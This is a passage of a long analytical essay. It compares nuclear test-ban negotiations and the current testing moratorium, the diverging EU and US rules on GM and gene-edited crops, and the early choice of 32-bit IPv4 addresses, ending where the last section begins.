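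Countries test nuclear weapons mainly to find out whether a new design works. A crude bomb may not need a test (the United States had never tested the type it dropped on Hiroshima), but a hydrogen bomb small enough for a missile is much harder to get right. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere from 1953 to 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Radioactive fallout from the tests got into food. A US government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

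### Bomb or earthquake?

An open-air test is easy to detect because its debris drifts around the world. A well-buried test may be detectable at a distance only by the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so every seismic station first records a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. But the signal from a small explosion thousands of kilometres away barely rises above the background noise, so analysts can't tell whether the first movement was a push or a pull.

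In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be policed. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb. New American data soon suggested that they had badly underestimated the difficulty of detection. Burr and Montford say that the new data were wrong, but the negotiators spent years arguing about them. Critics of a ban also thought up ways to cheat. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, recalled a military argument that the Soviets might test behind the moon.

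The United States proposed sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious shocks. For some years US officials wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, which were meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified shocks. That implies about 100 such shocks a year. If inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test site, 20 inspections would give them a 20 percent chance of catching a single secret test, but about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one in a series of ten. The chance of catching at least one of the ten would fall to about half with seven inspections and about a quarter with three.

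These odds depend as much on seismology as on diplomacy. If the number of unidentified shocks fell to 35, seven inspections would again cover a fifth of them. In 1962, American researchers found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes than they had assumed, which made it easier for the United States to ask for fewer inspections.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when only four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them. He was warning of what could happen if the test ban talks failed. His officials reasoned that under a full ban, a country that wanted the bomb would face more international pressure not to test and might be caught if it did.

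Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026). India was the only country to conduct its first nuclear test in the 1970s, the decade Kennedy was talking about.

The 1963 treaty probably did less to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, American promises to defend allies, and the difficulty of making bomb material. It did little about the countries closest to the bomb. France and China both refused to sign. France kept testing, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that an atmospheric ban would stop proliferation, because a country building its first bomb could test underground, but they thought the ban was worth trying.

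Nobody can say how many nuclear powers there would have been without the 1963 treaty. But the claim that the world needed a full test ban to avoid having 15 or more is false, because the number has stayed below 15 without one.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the US armed services, argued in April 1963 that the United States could achieve or keep superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". They feared that a ban might give away a lead that the country could not easily win back, especially if the Soviets cheated.

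### From twenty inspections to none

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it was stopping its nuclear tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviets and the British did the same. All three countries carried out more tests in September and October, then held no full-scale tests for nearly three years. France, which had made no such commitment, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

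The talks came closest to success in the spring of 1960. Negotiators agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban every test except small underground ones, with a moratorium on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the chance of a deal in Paris disappeared.

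The moratorium was only a set of parallel promises. Eisenhower had already said at the end of 1959 that the United States felt free to resume testing, though it would give notice. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Kennedy ordered underground tests within a week and atmospheric tests the following spring. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, still the record for one year.

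The two sides kept bargaining over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States lowered its demand from 20 to between eight and ten, and early in 1963 to seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work. The Soviet Union usually offered three. It withdrew that offer in late 1961, then offered two or three again in December 1962.

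Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American proposal. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a US State Department account, the Soviets believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately offered two to four inspections. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. The conversations were informal, with no interpreter.

On paper, the two sides were still four inspections a year apart. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a treaty that left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors. When Averell Harriman arrived in Moscow to negotiate for the United States, Khrushchev refused even one inspection. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The negotiators finished the limited treaty in ten days.

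Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." No compromise on the number of inspections could have met that objection. His suspicion of inspections had some basis, since Eisenhower had liked them partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

### Was a full ban there to be lost?

People who regret the 1963 treaty say that it delayed a full ban by a generation. The dates support them, since the United States went on testing until September 1992 and governments did not adopt a comprehensive treaty until 1996.

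The 1963 treaty moved nuclear testing underground but did not reduce it. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, over half of them American, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), an October speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. Only about 550 of these took place before 1963. The average rose from about 30 tests a year from 1945 to 1962 to about 50 a year from 1963 to 1992, and nearly all of the later American and Soviet tests were underground.

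Harriman himself later called the failure to stop all testing a missed opportunity. The usual example of the consequences is the missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. These missiles made the arms race more dangerous because one of them could in principle destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gives an advantage to whichever side fires first. The United States deployed its first in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. The warheads for the first two American types, Minuteman III and Poseidon, were new designs whose developers relied on underground tests.

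A full ban would have denied them those tests, but they might have managed with older warheads. The Polaris A-3 missile, in service from 1964, already carried three, which it scattered around a single target. The new part was mostly the guidance that aims each warhead separately, and a test ban doesn't cover guidance. A ban would probably have delayed missiles with separately aimed warheads or made commanders trust them less, but it's much less clear that it would have prevented them.

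There is also a strong argument that Kennedy could not have got a full ban through the Senate. The limited treaty passed by 80 to 19, after Kennedy had campaigned hard for it and won the Joint Chiefs' grudging support. Because a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, it would have failed if 15 of the 80 had switched sides. A full ban would have kept the inspection problem that the limited treaty avoided, and the Chiefs would probably have testified against it. Burr and Montford think the Chiefs' opposition would have been enough to defeat it.

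The Senate's later behaviour supports the same conclusion. In 1999 it rejected the comprehensive test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, even though the Cold War was over, seismic instruments were far better than in 1963, and the United States had not conducted a nuclear test for seven years.

A full ban in July 1963 would have required Khrushchev to accept inspectors, whom he did not want in any number, and the consent of a Senate that was probably unwilling. The claim that a window was missed that summer is therefore probably false. Spring 1960 is a better candidate for a missed window. The threshold then under discussion was thought to correspond to an explosion of about 20 kilotons, far lower than any limit the two countries put on underground tests in the next thirty years. We cannot know whether the Paris summit would have settled the last two issues or whether the Senate would have agreed.

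### How ending fallout changed the politics

The limited treaty did what most people who feared fallout wanted. Fallout was also the hardest effect of testing to undo. Strontium-90, one of its worst components, has a half-life of about 29 years, so roughly a fifth of what the 1962 tests released remains.

But Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also unexpectedly reduced public pressure for a full ban, because it ended the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. Parents who had worried about strontium in milk had much less reason to worry about explosions deep under Nevada.

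Meanwhile, the opponents of a full ban got stronger. Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support for the partial ban by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. As Pierson's account of politics predicts, the partial ban therefore increased the number of people whose work depended on there being no full one.

The timing fits this explanation, but relations between the superpowers also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Vietnam War soon gave American protesters a more urgent cause. France provides a rough comparison. It went on testing in the open air over the Pacific, and in 1973 Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. France moved its tests underground after 1974 and continued for two more decades, which looks like the same effect. But its underground tests in 1995 set off protests around the world,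 so people could still object strongly to testing that produced no cloud.

This doesn't mean campaigners should have refused the partial deal. To keep the public frightened of fallout, they would have had to let the fallout continue. That would certainly have killed people, and public pressure was unlikely ever to persuade Khrushchev, the Joint Chiefs and the Senate to accept a full ban.

A better partial treaty might have made a full ban easier to reach. Any amendment to the 1963 treaty needs the agreement of all three original parties, so Washington, London and Moscow each have a veto. In January 1991 other members used the amendment procedure to call a conference on turning the treaty into a full ban, but opposition from the United States and Britain was enough to block the change.

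The treaty may also have helped later talks by getting the American and Soviet governments used to making agreements. The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. But it's hard to separate this effect from that of the Cuban missile crisis, because the fear it caused helped both the test ban and the non-proliferation effort. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, had begun sounding out allies about non-proliferation in December 1962, months before the test ban.

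Hall (2026) writes in *30 years later* that talks on a comprehensive test ban made serious progress only after governments extended the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. The countries without nuclear weapons had wanted a full test ban in return. If the 1963 treaty helped bring about the 1968 treaty, it also helped, indirectly and decades later, to produce a full ban.

### The full ban arrives, almost

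| Agreement | What it stopped | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1958 | All American, Soviet and British tests | Collapsed in 1961 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater | In force since October 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | In force since 1990 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Not in force |

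The 1974 treaty limited tests to about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, high enough for most of what weapons designers wanted to do. Even so, Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that it was stuck in the Senate under President Reagan because of arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988, 25 years after Khrushchev refused foreign inspectors, Soviet leaders accepted them, and each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site.

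Testing stopped before the full treaty existed. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France paused in 1992, carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996, and then stopped for good. China stopped in 1996. Seismology had improved a lot by then, but the main change was that the Cold War had ended and many politicians no longer saw a purpose in more tests. The US halt began with an act of Congress.

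Negotiators in Geneva, who worked by consensus, could not agree on the comprehensive treaty, so it went to the UN General Assembly, which passed it by 158 to 3 in September 1996. The treaty can come into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Its drafters chose this rule so that no country with a nuclear industry could stay outside, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. As of September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Nine of the 44 have still not ratified. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have not.

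Most countries have behaved as if the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 were in force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and September 2017. No other country is known to have exploded a nuclear weapon since 1996.

The treaty's monitoring network also works, and much better than the one the Geneva experts imagined. It can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the experts' five kilotons, and it detected all six North Korean tests, according to its operator, the test-ban organisation CTBTO (2026). On-site inspections, which the negotiators fought over in 1963, are still missing because the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

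### Restraint can be reversed too

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023, saying it was only matching the American position. On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It wasn't clear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some people thought he meant missile tests. The energy secretary soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions.

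In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China's ambassador denied it (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The CTBTO (2026) said that its stations had recorded two very small shocks 12 seconds apart that day, well below the size at which it can identify a nuclear test. Kimball calls the available data inconclusive. The dispute repeats the argument of 1958 over much smaller explosions, and there is still no way to send inspectors to the site.

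By early December 2026 no country was known to have resumed nuclear test explosions. The United States set off an underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September, but it was a chemical one, meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency that looks after the American nuclear arsenal. In the Arms Control Association's September talk, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball said the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing in 2026, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. Also in September, North Korea rejected an international call to stop nuclear tests, as CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026) reports.

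The moratorium is therefore holding, but a government could resume testing without anyone else's agreement. It would only have to prepare a site and accept the political consequences, whereas bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force requires nine more ratifications. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, warned in November that if one major nuclear power tested, others would probably follow in a "domino effect", according to Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency.

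History partly supports Floyd. In 1961 the United States resumed testing about two weeks after the Soviet Union did, and 1962 set the record for the most nuclear tests in a year. In 1998 Pakistan tested within three weeks of India, but none of the five older nuclear powers resumed testing then or after North Korea's tests. Countries seem to match their rivals' tests but can ignore those of a distant newcomer. If the United States, Russia or China tested, the response would be more like that of 1961.

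## GM crops: approval rules that split Europe and America

Each country can decide for itself which crops its farmers may plant, whereas a nuclear test ban could work only if rivals agreed to it. In the 1990s the United States and the European Union considered the same new crops, often from the same companies, and regulated them very differently. Comparing the two provides the best available evidence of what an early choice about GM crops changed.

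A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered directly, usually by adding a gene from another species. They either use a soil bacterium that naturally inserts DNA into plants or fire DNA-coated metal particles at plant cells, then grow whole plants from the cells that took up the gene. Nearly all the GM crops farmers plant are insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant, or both. Insect-resistant Bt crops use a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* to make a protein that kills certain insects. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller such as glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. American farmers began planting both types on a large scale in 1996.

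### A gene nobody can recall, an industry nobody can win back

In June 1998 the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* article *The Seeds of Disaster* that "once genetic material has been released into the environment it cannot be recalled." He accepted that the chance of a major problem might be slight, but doubted that anyone knew how to clean up pollution that reproduces itself. He also predicted that GM crops would breed with wild relatives to create weeds resistant to weedkiller. He thought that within ten years virtually all the world's soya, maize, wheat and rice might come from a few GM varieties unless consumers objected. Farmers Weekly's *Prince launches attack on GM crops* (1998) reported that GM soya was already entering Britain in large quantities, mixed with ordinary soya.

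Supporters of the industry made the opposite window claim, that Europe would lose the industry if it hesitated. In *Biotechnology and its diffusion*, a chapter of *Growth, competitiveness, employment* (1993), the European Commission partly blamed "technology hostility" for holding back European biotechnology. It counted $2.2 billion of investment that had left for the United States and Japan since 1984. In March 2003 the research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, warned that unless Europe reversed the trend immediately, it would depend on technology from elsewhere "within the next ten years" (Carstens 2003, *Public hostility scaring biotech companies away, warns Busquin*).

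### Old laws in America, a new one in Europe

The White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology in 1986. It used existing laws and divided GM products among three agencies that already regulated similar products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles food safety, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles plants that make pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles plants that might harm other plants. Companies did not have to consult the FDA before selling a GM food, but they usually did, according to Stewart and Johanson (1999) in *Policy in Flux*.

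Under USDA rules from 1987, a developer tests a new plant in controlled field trials. The developer can then petition for "nonregulated status", which lets farmers plant the crop like any other. The USDA had granted this status to 36 plants by late 1998.

The EU's 1990 directive regulated organisms because they were genetically modified, whatever their traits, so anyone who wanted to release one needed approval. The company applied to one government, and if any other government objected, all of them voted. An approval then applied throughout the EU. A new directive replaced the 1990 one in 2001. It limited approvals to ten years at a time and required companies to monitor the crop's effects.

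USDA's rules depend partly on how a developer made the plant, so the common contrast between "product-based" American rules and "process-based" European ones is only roughly right. The USDA rules apply to genetically engineered plants that contain DNA from a plant pest, such as the soil bacterium used to insert genes, or that the department has reason to think are pests. A developer who used the particle method and no pest DNA could sometimes avoid them. The bigger difference was that European governments had a vote on each crop.

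### Fifteen governments and one maize

In April 1996 the EU's fifteen governments voted on a Bt maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy. Six voted for it and four against, four abstained, and one cast an invalid vote. Bigger countries had more votes, and the six in favour had 34 of the 87, short of the 62 they needed. When ministers discussed the maize in June, only one government supported it. But the directive let the Commission approve the maize if ministers failed to decide, and it did so in January 1997, after three scientific committees had found the maize safe.

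Austria banned the maize three weeks later, and Luxembourg followed in March. France, which had sponsored the application, insisted on a label that the Commission had not required. The directive allowed "provisional" national bans if a government had good reason to suspect harm. The scientific committees found no new evidence in Austria's case, but the Commission needed the governments' support to lift the bans and couldn't get it. The governments had also been unable to agree on approving the maize.

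IATP, an American farm-policy institute, noted that by October 1999 the EU had approved no new GM crop since April 1998. According to Coss (1999), environment ministers had called in June 1999 for an effective ban on new approvals until the EU rewrote its GM directive. The EU did that in 2001, but the freeze continued because several governments now wanted rules on labelling and tracing GM food first. Those rules applied from April 2004. A month later the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import, which ended the freeze after about six years.

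The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 its panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" by freezing approvals, and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal. The EU could therefore comply by resuming its processing of applications, without changing the law.

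The EU approved dozens of crops for import over the following years, but hardly any for planting. The American seed company Pioneer had applied in 2001 to sell another insect-resistant maize to European farmers. When ministers discussed it in February 2014, 19 of 28 governments opposed it and five supported it, but the opposition was too small to reject it under the voting rules. The European Commission could then have approved the maize, but did not.

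In 2015 the EU let governments ban the planting of GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Seventeen countries, and regions of two others, used this power that year. The Commission had hoped that governments free to ban a crop at home would stop blocking it elsewhere, but most kept voting as before.

### Why the European rules lasted

The EU can change its GM law only if the Commission proposes a new one and both the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments accept it. Needing so many approvals would have slowed any change. Governments, companies and campaigners argued about the rules almost continuously, so fading attention, which may explain why so many ballot measures last, explains little about why the GM rules did.

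*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, attributes much of the split to changes in the politics of risk in Europe. The rules alone don't explain it, since the EU approved several crops under the 1990 directive before the freeze. In March 1996, a month before the first vote on the maize, the British government announced that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people who ate beef, after years of saying that beef was safe. By the time GM soya arrived that autumn, many Europeans had stopped believing official reassurances about food.

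British shoppers were at first willing to buy GM food. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. By 1999 the big British chains were promising to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the purée disappeared from the shelves.

Compulsory labels then made those promises hard to reverse. A supermarket that stocked a labelled product risked a campaign against it, so manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label. Shoppers therefore rarely saw GM food and had little chance to get used to it. However, meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no label, and Europeans have eaten them for decades, mostly without being told. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it GM.

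For most of this period the European rules don't fit the definition of lock-in, because many Europeans still wanted them. A survey that Carstens described in 2003 found majority opposition to GM crops in six of the fifteen member states, and overall support for GM food in only four. Richardson, an EU official, predicted in 1999 that acceptance "may even take a generation", which now looks like a good forecast.

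### Gene editing reopens the question

Gene editing gave Europe and America a chance to revise their rules. Tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen place, and the cell changes the sequence as it repairs the cut. The finished plant may contain no foreign DNA, and some edits are identical to natural mutations.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the 2001 directive. Plants that breeders had mutated at random with radiation or chemicals remained exempt, because those methods had a long safety record. A Commission study concluded in 2021 that the law was unfit for many edited plants, partly because laboratories could not always tell them from conventional ones. The Commission proposed a new law in 2023, and Parliament and the governments adopted it on 17 June 2026.

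The European Union's law *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sets up two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. They can't contain DNA from species they couldn't cross with, and the law limits the size and number of their genetic changes. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the GM rules. Food made from it needs no GM label, though seed bags must have a label identifying their contents. For now, organic farmers can't use these plants.

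Everything else made with these techniques goes into category 2. It stays under the GM rules, with some adjustments, and governments can still ban its planting. Category 2 always includes plants edited to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide, the two traits that made GM crops so popular in America. The German seed company KWS welcomes the law in *Genome editing* (2026) but points out that these traits bring farmers elsewhere "major productivity benefits". Inf'OGM (2026), a French group critical of GM crops, objects that the law deregulates most of the edited plants that companies have announced.

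The European Commission says the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. The second date is almost exactly ten years after the court ruling. England inherited the same EU rules when Britain left the single market at the end of 2020. Parliament in London passed its own gene-editing law in March 2023, and the new system opened for plants in November 2025. England started later and will have finished more than two and a half years earlier, which suggests that the EU's many veto players caused delay. But England also kept the old rules for crops with genes from unrelated species, despite having fewer veto players, so a lack of political demand probably better explains why those rules survive.

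American regulators revised their rules more often, but in small steps. They amended the 1987 rules six times before replacing them completely in May 2020, according to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026). The 2020 rule exempted some plants that breeders could have produced conventionally, and at least 99 plants received exemptions. For other plants, regulators began with a quick check of whether the plants could plausibly act as pests, and some reviews took about 41 days on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

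Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California struck down the department's 2020 rule. The judge found that the department had said for more than a decade that it should also use its powers over noxious weeds, then issued a rule that did the opposite without explaining why. Informa Markets' *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants* quotes the judge's further finding that the department ignored evidence against the scientific premise of its exemption for conventional-type changes. The old rules came back into force. Decisions already made under the 2020 rule stayed valid, and the department was accepting petitions again by March 2025, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. In November 2026 it announced a new petition, for a GM corn, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *APHIS Seeks Comment on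 Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*.

The first complete revision of the American rules came after 33 years and was in force for only four and a half. The department is now trying again, and in May 2026 it asked the public whether it should stop distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms at all. The judge objected mainly to how the department had justified the 2020 rule, so a better-argued version might survive.

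### What the delay cost

By 1996 the two systems were already producing different results, and the gap on farms became enormous.

| | GM farm products on the market, 1996 | GM crops planted in 2019 (million hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 | 71.5 |
| Canada | 11 | 12.5 |
| Japan | 7 | almost none |
| European Union | 4 | 0.1 |

The 1996 figures are from a Commission report that Stewart and Johanson cite. In 2019, farmers planted about 190 million hectares of GM crops worldwide. Brazil, which legalised GM crops later than the United States, had 52.8 million of those hectares. The EU had about 0.06 percent of the world total, all in Spain and Portugal, and grew only a single Bt maize that the Commission had approved in 1998.

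Japan's experience suggests that approval rules don't explain the whole gap. Its government has cleared well over a hundred GM crop types for planting, but its farmers grow no GM food crops commercially because they doubt that people would buy them. Even with faster approvals, Europe might have looked more like Japan than like the United States. Spain, however, is evidence that approval rules do matter. Its farmers can plant the Bt maize, many of them have trouble with the insect it kills, and in 2019 they used it on about 30 percent of Spain's maize land.

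Researchers at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that the restrictions cost EU farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year, only about 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the value of EU farm output. Poorer countries may have lost more. A 2014 review of 147 studies found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent on average, with larger gains in developing countries. In a 2025 editorial, *Innovation and biotechnology*, Smyth and Pavlovich partly blame bans and regulatory barriers for continuing hunger, especially in Africa. They do not estimate how much hunger the rules caused, and war and poverty would have caused much of that hunger anyway.

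Research left Europe, as Busquin had warned. GM field trials in the EU had already fallen by 76 percent between 1998 and his speech in 2003, and 39 percent of the companies and institutes in a Commission study said they had cancelled GM projects. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. By 2013, Busquin's deadline, the only GM crop on European farms used a trait from the American company Monsanto.

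In 2018 Bayer, another German company, bought Monsanto for about $63 billion. To satisfy competition authorities, it sold a large part of its own seed business to BASF. Two German companies therefore became leading owners of GM crop technology, though much of the research stayed in America. "For good" was too strong about who would own the industry, but it still looks plausible about where the laboratories are. The new law will test that from 2028 by giving companies more reason to develop edited crops in Europe.

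### Which plants could anyone call back?

How easily people can remove an escaped GM plant depends mostly on the plant. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a Bt corn, for animal feed only, because its protein broke down slowly in digestion and might cause allergies. Farmers planted it on less than 1 percent of American corn land, but in September 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 food products, and StarLink's owner bought back harvests and withdrew the seed. Tests on people who had reported allergic reactions found no sign that StarLink had caused them.

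By 2008 StarLink corn had become so rare that the EPA advised against further routine testing. Corn can't survive for long without a farmer, has no wild relatives to breed with in most of the United States, and usually grows from seed that American farmers buy new each year. The recall would have been much harder in Mexico, where farmers save and exchange seed from traditional varieties. Even in the United States it took about eight years, and a settlement with farmers who had not grown StarLink came to $110 million.

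Canola, a type of oilseed rape, survives better outside farm fields. Researchers who surveyed roadsides in North Dakota in 2010 found it at nearly half of their stops, and about 80 percent of the plants they tested carried a gene for herbicide tolerance. Two plants each tolerated two herbicides, a combination that no company sold, so the GM plants had probably bred with one another. Seed spilled from trucks replaces many of these plants every year, and nobody knows how many would remain if farmers stopped growing GM canola. In Quebec, a herbicide tolerance gene from canola persisted in a weedy relative for at least six years, although the hybrids became much rarer.

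The clearest failed recall involved a grass for golf courses. In 2003 wind carried seed and pollen from an Oregon trial of creeping bentgrass that the garden company Scotts and Monsanto had made tolerant to glyphosate. Government scientists detected its pollen up to 21 kilometres away, and wild grasses picked up the gene. More of the grass later appeared along irrigation canals near the border with Idaho, probably from other trial fields. Bentgrass is hard to eradicate because it lives for years, has tiny seeds and crosses with wild grasses, and this variety also survives glyphosate, the most convenient weedkiller. Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty and spent years removing plants, but never got all of them. USDA lifted its restrictions on the grass in 2017.

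Herbicide-resistant weeds have cost farmers far more than any escaped crop. The Prince of Wales was right to expect them, but mostly wrong about the cause. Farmers who planted tolerant crops sprayed the same chemical over huge areas year after year, and the few weeds that survived left the most descendants. More than 50 species now have populations that resist glyphosate. Farmers can control them by using other chemicals, ploughing or changing crops, but nobody has made a widespread population susceptible again. The prince's warning about staple crops was half right. By 2008 GM varieties covered about 70 percent of the world's soya land and a quarter of its maize land, but almost none of its wheat or rice.

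His broader claim that released genes "cannot be recalled" is false for StarLink in the United States but true so far for bentgrass. Regulators can often predict whether a gene can be recalled by asking whether the plant lives without farmers, spreads easily and has wild relatives nearby. In August 2026 USDA deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the blight that killed billions of these trees (Bergeson 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). Supporters want the tree to spread through wild forests, which would make it among the hardest plants to recall.

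### The sterile seed nobody sold

Plants whose seeds would not germinate might have made released crops easier to recall. In March 1998 the USDA and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company, received a patent on a way to make such plants. The main purpose was to stop farmers from saving seed instead of buying it. Campaigners named the technology "Terminator" and warned that it would hurt poor farmers, who often depend on saved seed. Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in October 1999 not to sell such seeds.

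In May 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that the United States has never joined, recommended that governments not approve even field tests of crops engineered to produce sterile seeds until there was enough scientific evidence to justify the tests. They reaffirmed this in 2006 after some governments tried to weaken it. India and Brazil went further and banned the technology by law.

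No company is known to have sold a crop with the trait, so the recommendation has held for 26 years although it is not binding. It was easier to maintain than most moratoriums because Monsanto had already backed down, the genetic switches were complicated and had not proved reliable in the field, and companies could get much of the same benefit from contracts and from hybrid seed, which farmers already replaced each year. The recommendation also discouraged work on a possible safeguard. Sterile seeds could have limited how far some GM plants spread, although pollen could still have carried the genes to neighbouring fields. Many campaigners who said released genes could never be recalled also opposed sterile seed, because they feared farmers would lose control of their seed.

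## Internet addresses: replacing a standard everyone already uses

The owner of a computer can't switch to a new internet address format alone, because every computer it exchanges data with has to be able to read that format too. Engineers have been trying to replace the internet's address format since the early 1990s, and by 2026 they were about halfway done.

A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow when they exchange data. Under the Internet Protocol (IP), computers split data into packets and put the IP addresses of the sender and the receiver at the front of each one. Machines called routers use the receiver's address to decide where to pass the packet next. In version 4 of the protocol, IPv4, an address is a 32-bit number. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so there are 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion, roughly one for every two people alive today.

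### An experiment that got out

Vint Cerf chose 32-bit addresses in 1977, when he ran the internet project at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In an email to a list of internet veterans, *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?* (2019), Cerf recalls that one camp wanted 32 bits, another 128, and a third variable-length addresses. Programmers disliked variable lengths because a computer would need extra steps to find each part of the packet. Cerf thought 128 bits was "way over the top". Lines then carried 50 kilobits a second, so the longer addresses would have added about four milliseconds to every packet.

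Cerf and his colleague Bob Kahn had guessed that 128 countries might each build two national networks. Eight bits could number those 256 networks, and the other 24 bits allowed about 16 million computers on each, according to Cerf's explanation quoted in *IPv4 address length technical design*, a 2012 discussion among network operators. Computers were then large, expensive machines shared by many people, so 16 million seemed plenty.

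Cerf also thought he was choosing an address size for a trial. In *IPv4 address size debate* (Cerf, 2009), he wrote that he had expected to "design a production version" if the trial succeeded, and added, "We sort of neglected that step." He later told Computerworld that IPv4 had "escaped the lab".

At least one engineer objected when a change would have affected few computers. The official host table still listed only 213 in August 1981. Callon (2019), writing in the same email discussion as Cerf, recalls privately urging him in 1980 to use 64-bit addresses, and Cerf replying that this would be too disruptive. Ruizendaal (2019) suggests in the discussion that 64-bit addresses would have been about as disruptive as a change that engineers did make in 1981. Jack Haverty, who had worked on the early internet, suspects that Cerf didn't want to halt other experiments for the year or two that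 rewriting the software would take. These are memories from almost forty years later, but Cerf gives much the same reason himself.

### A few hundred computers, one deadline

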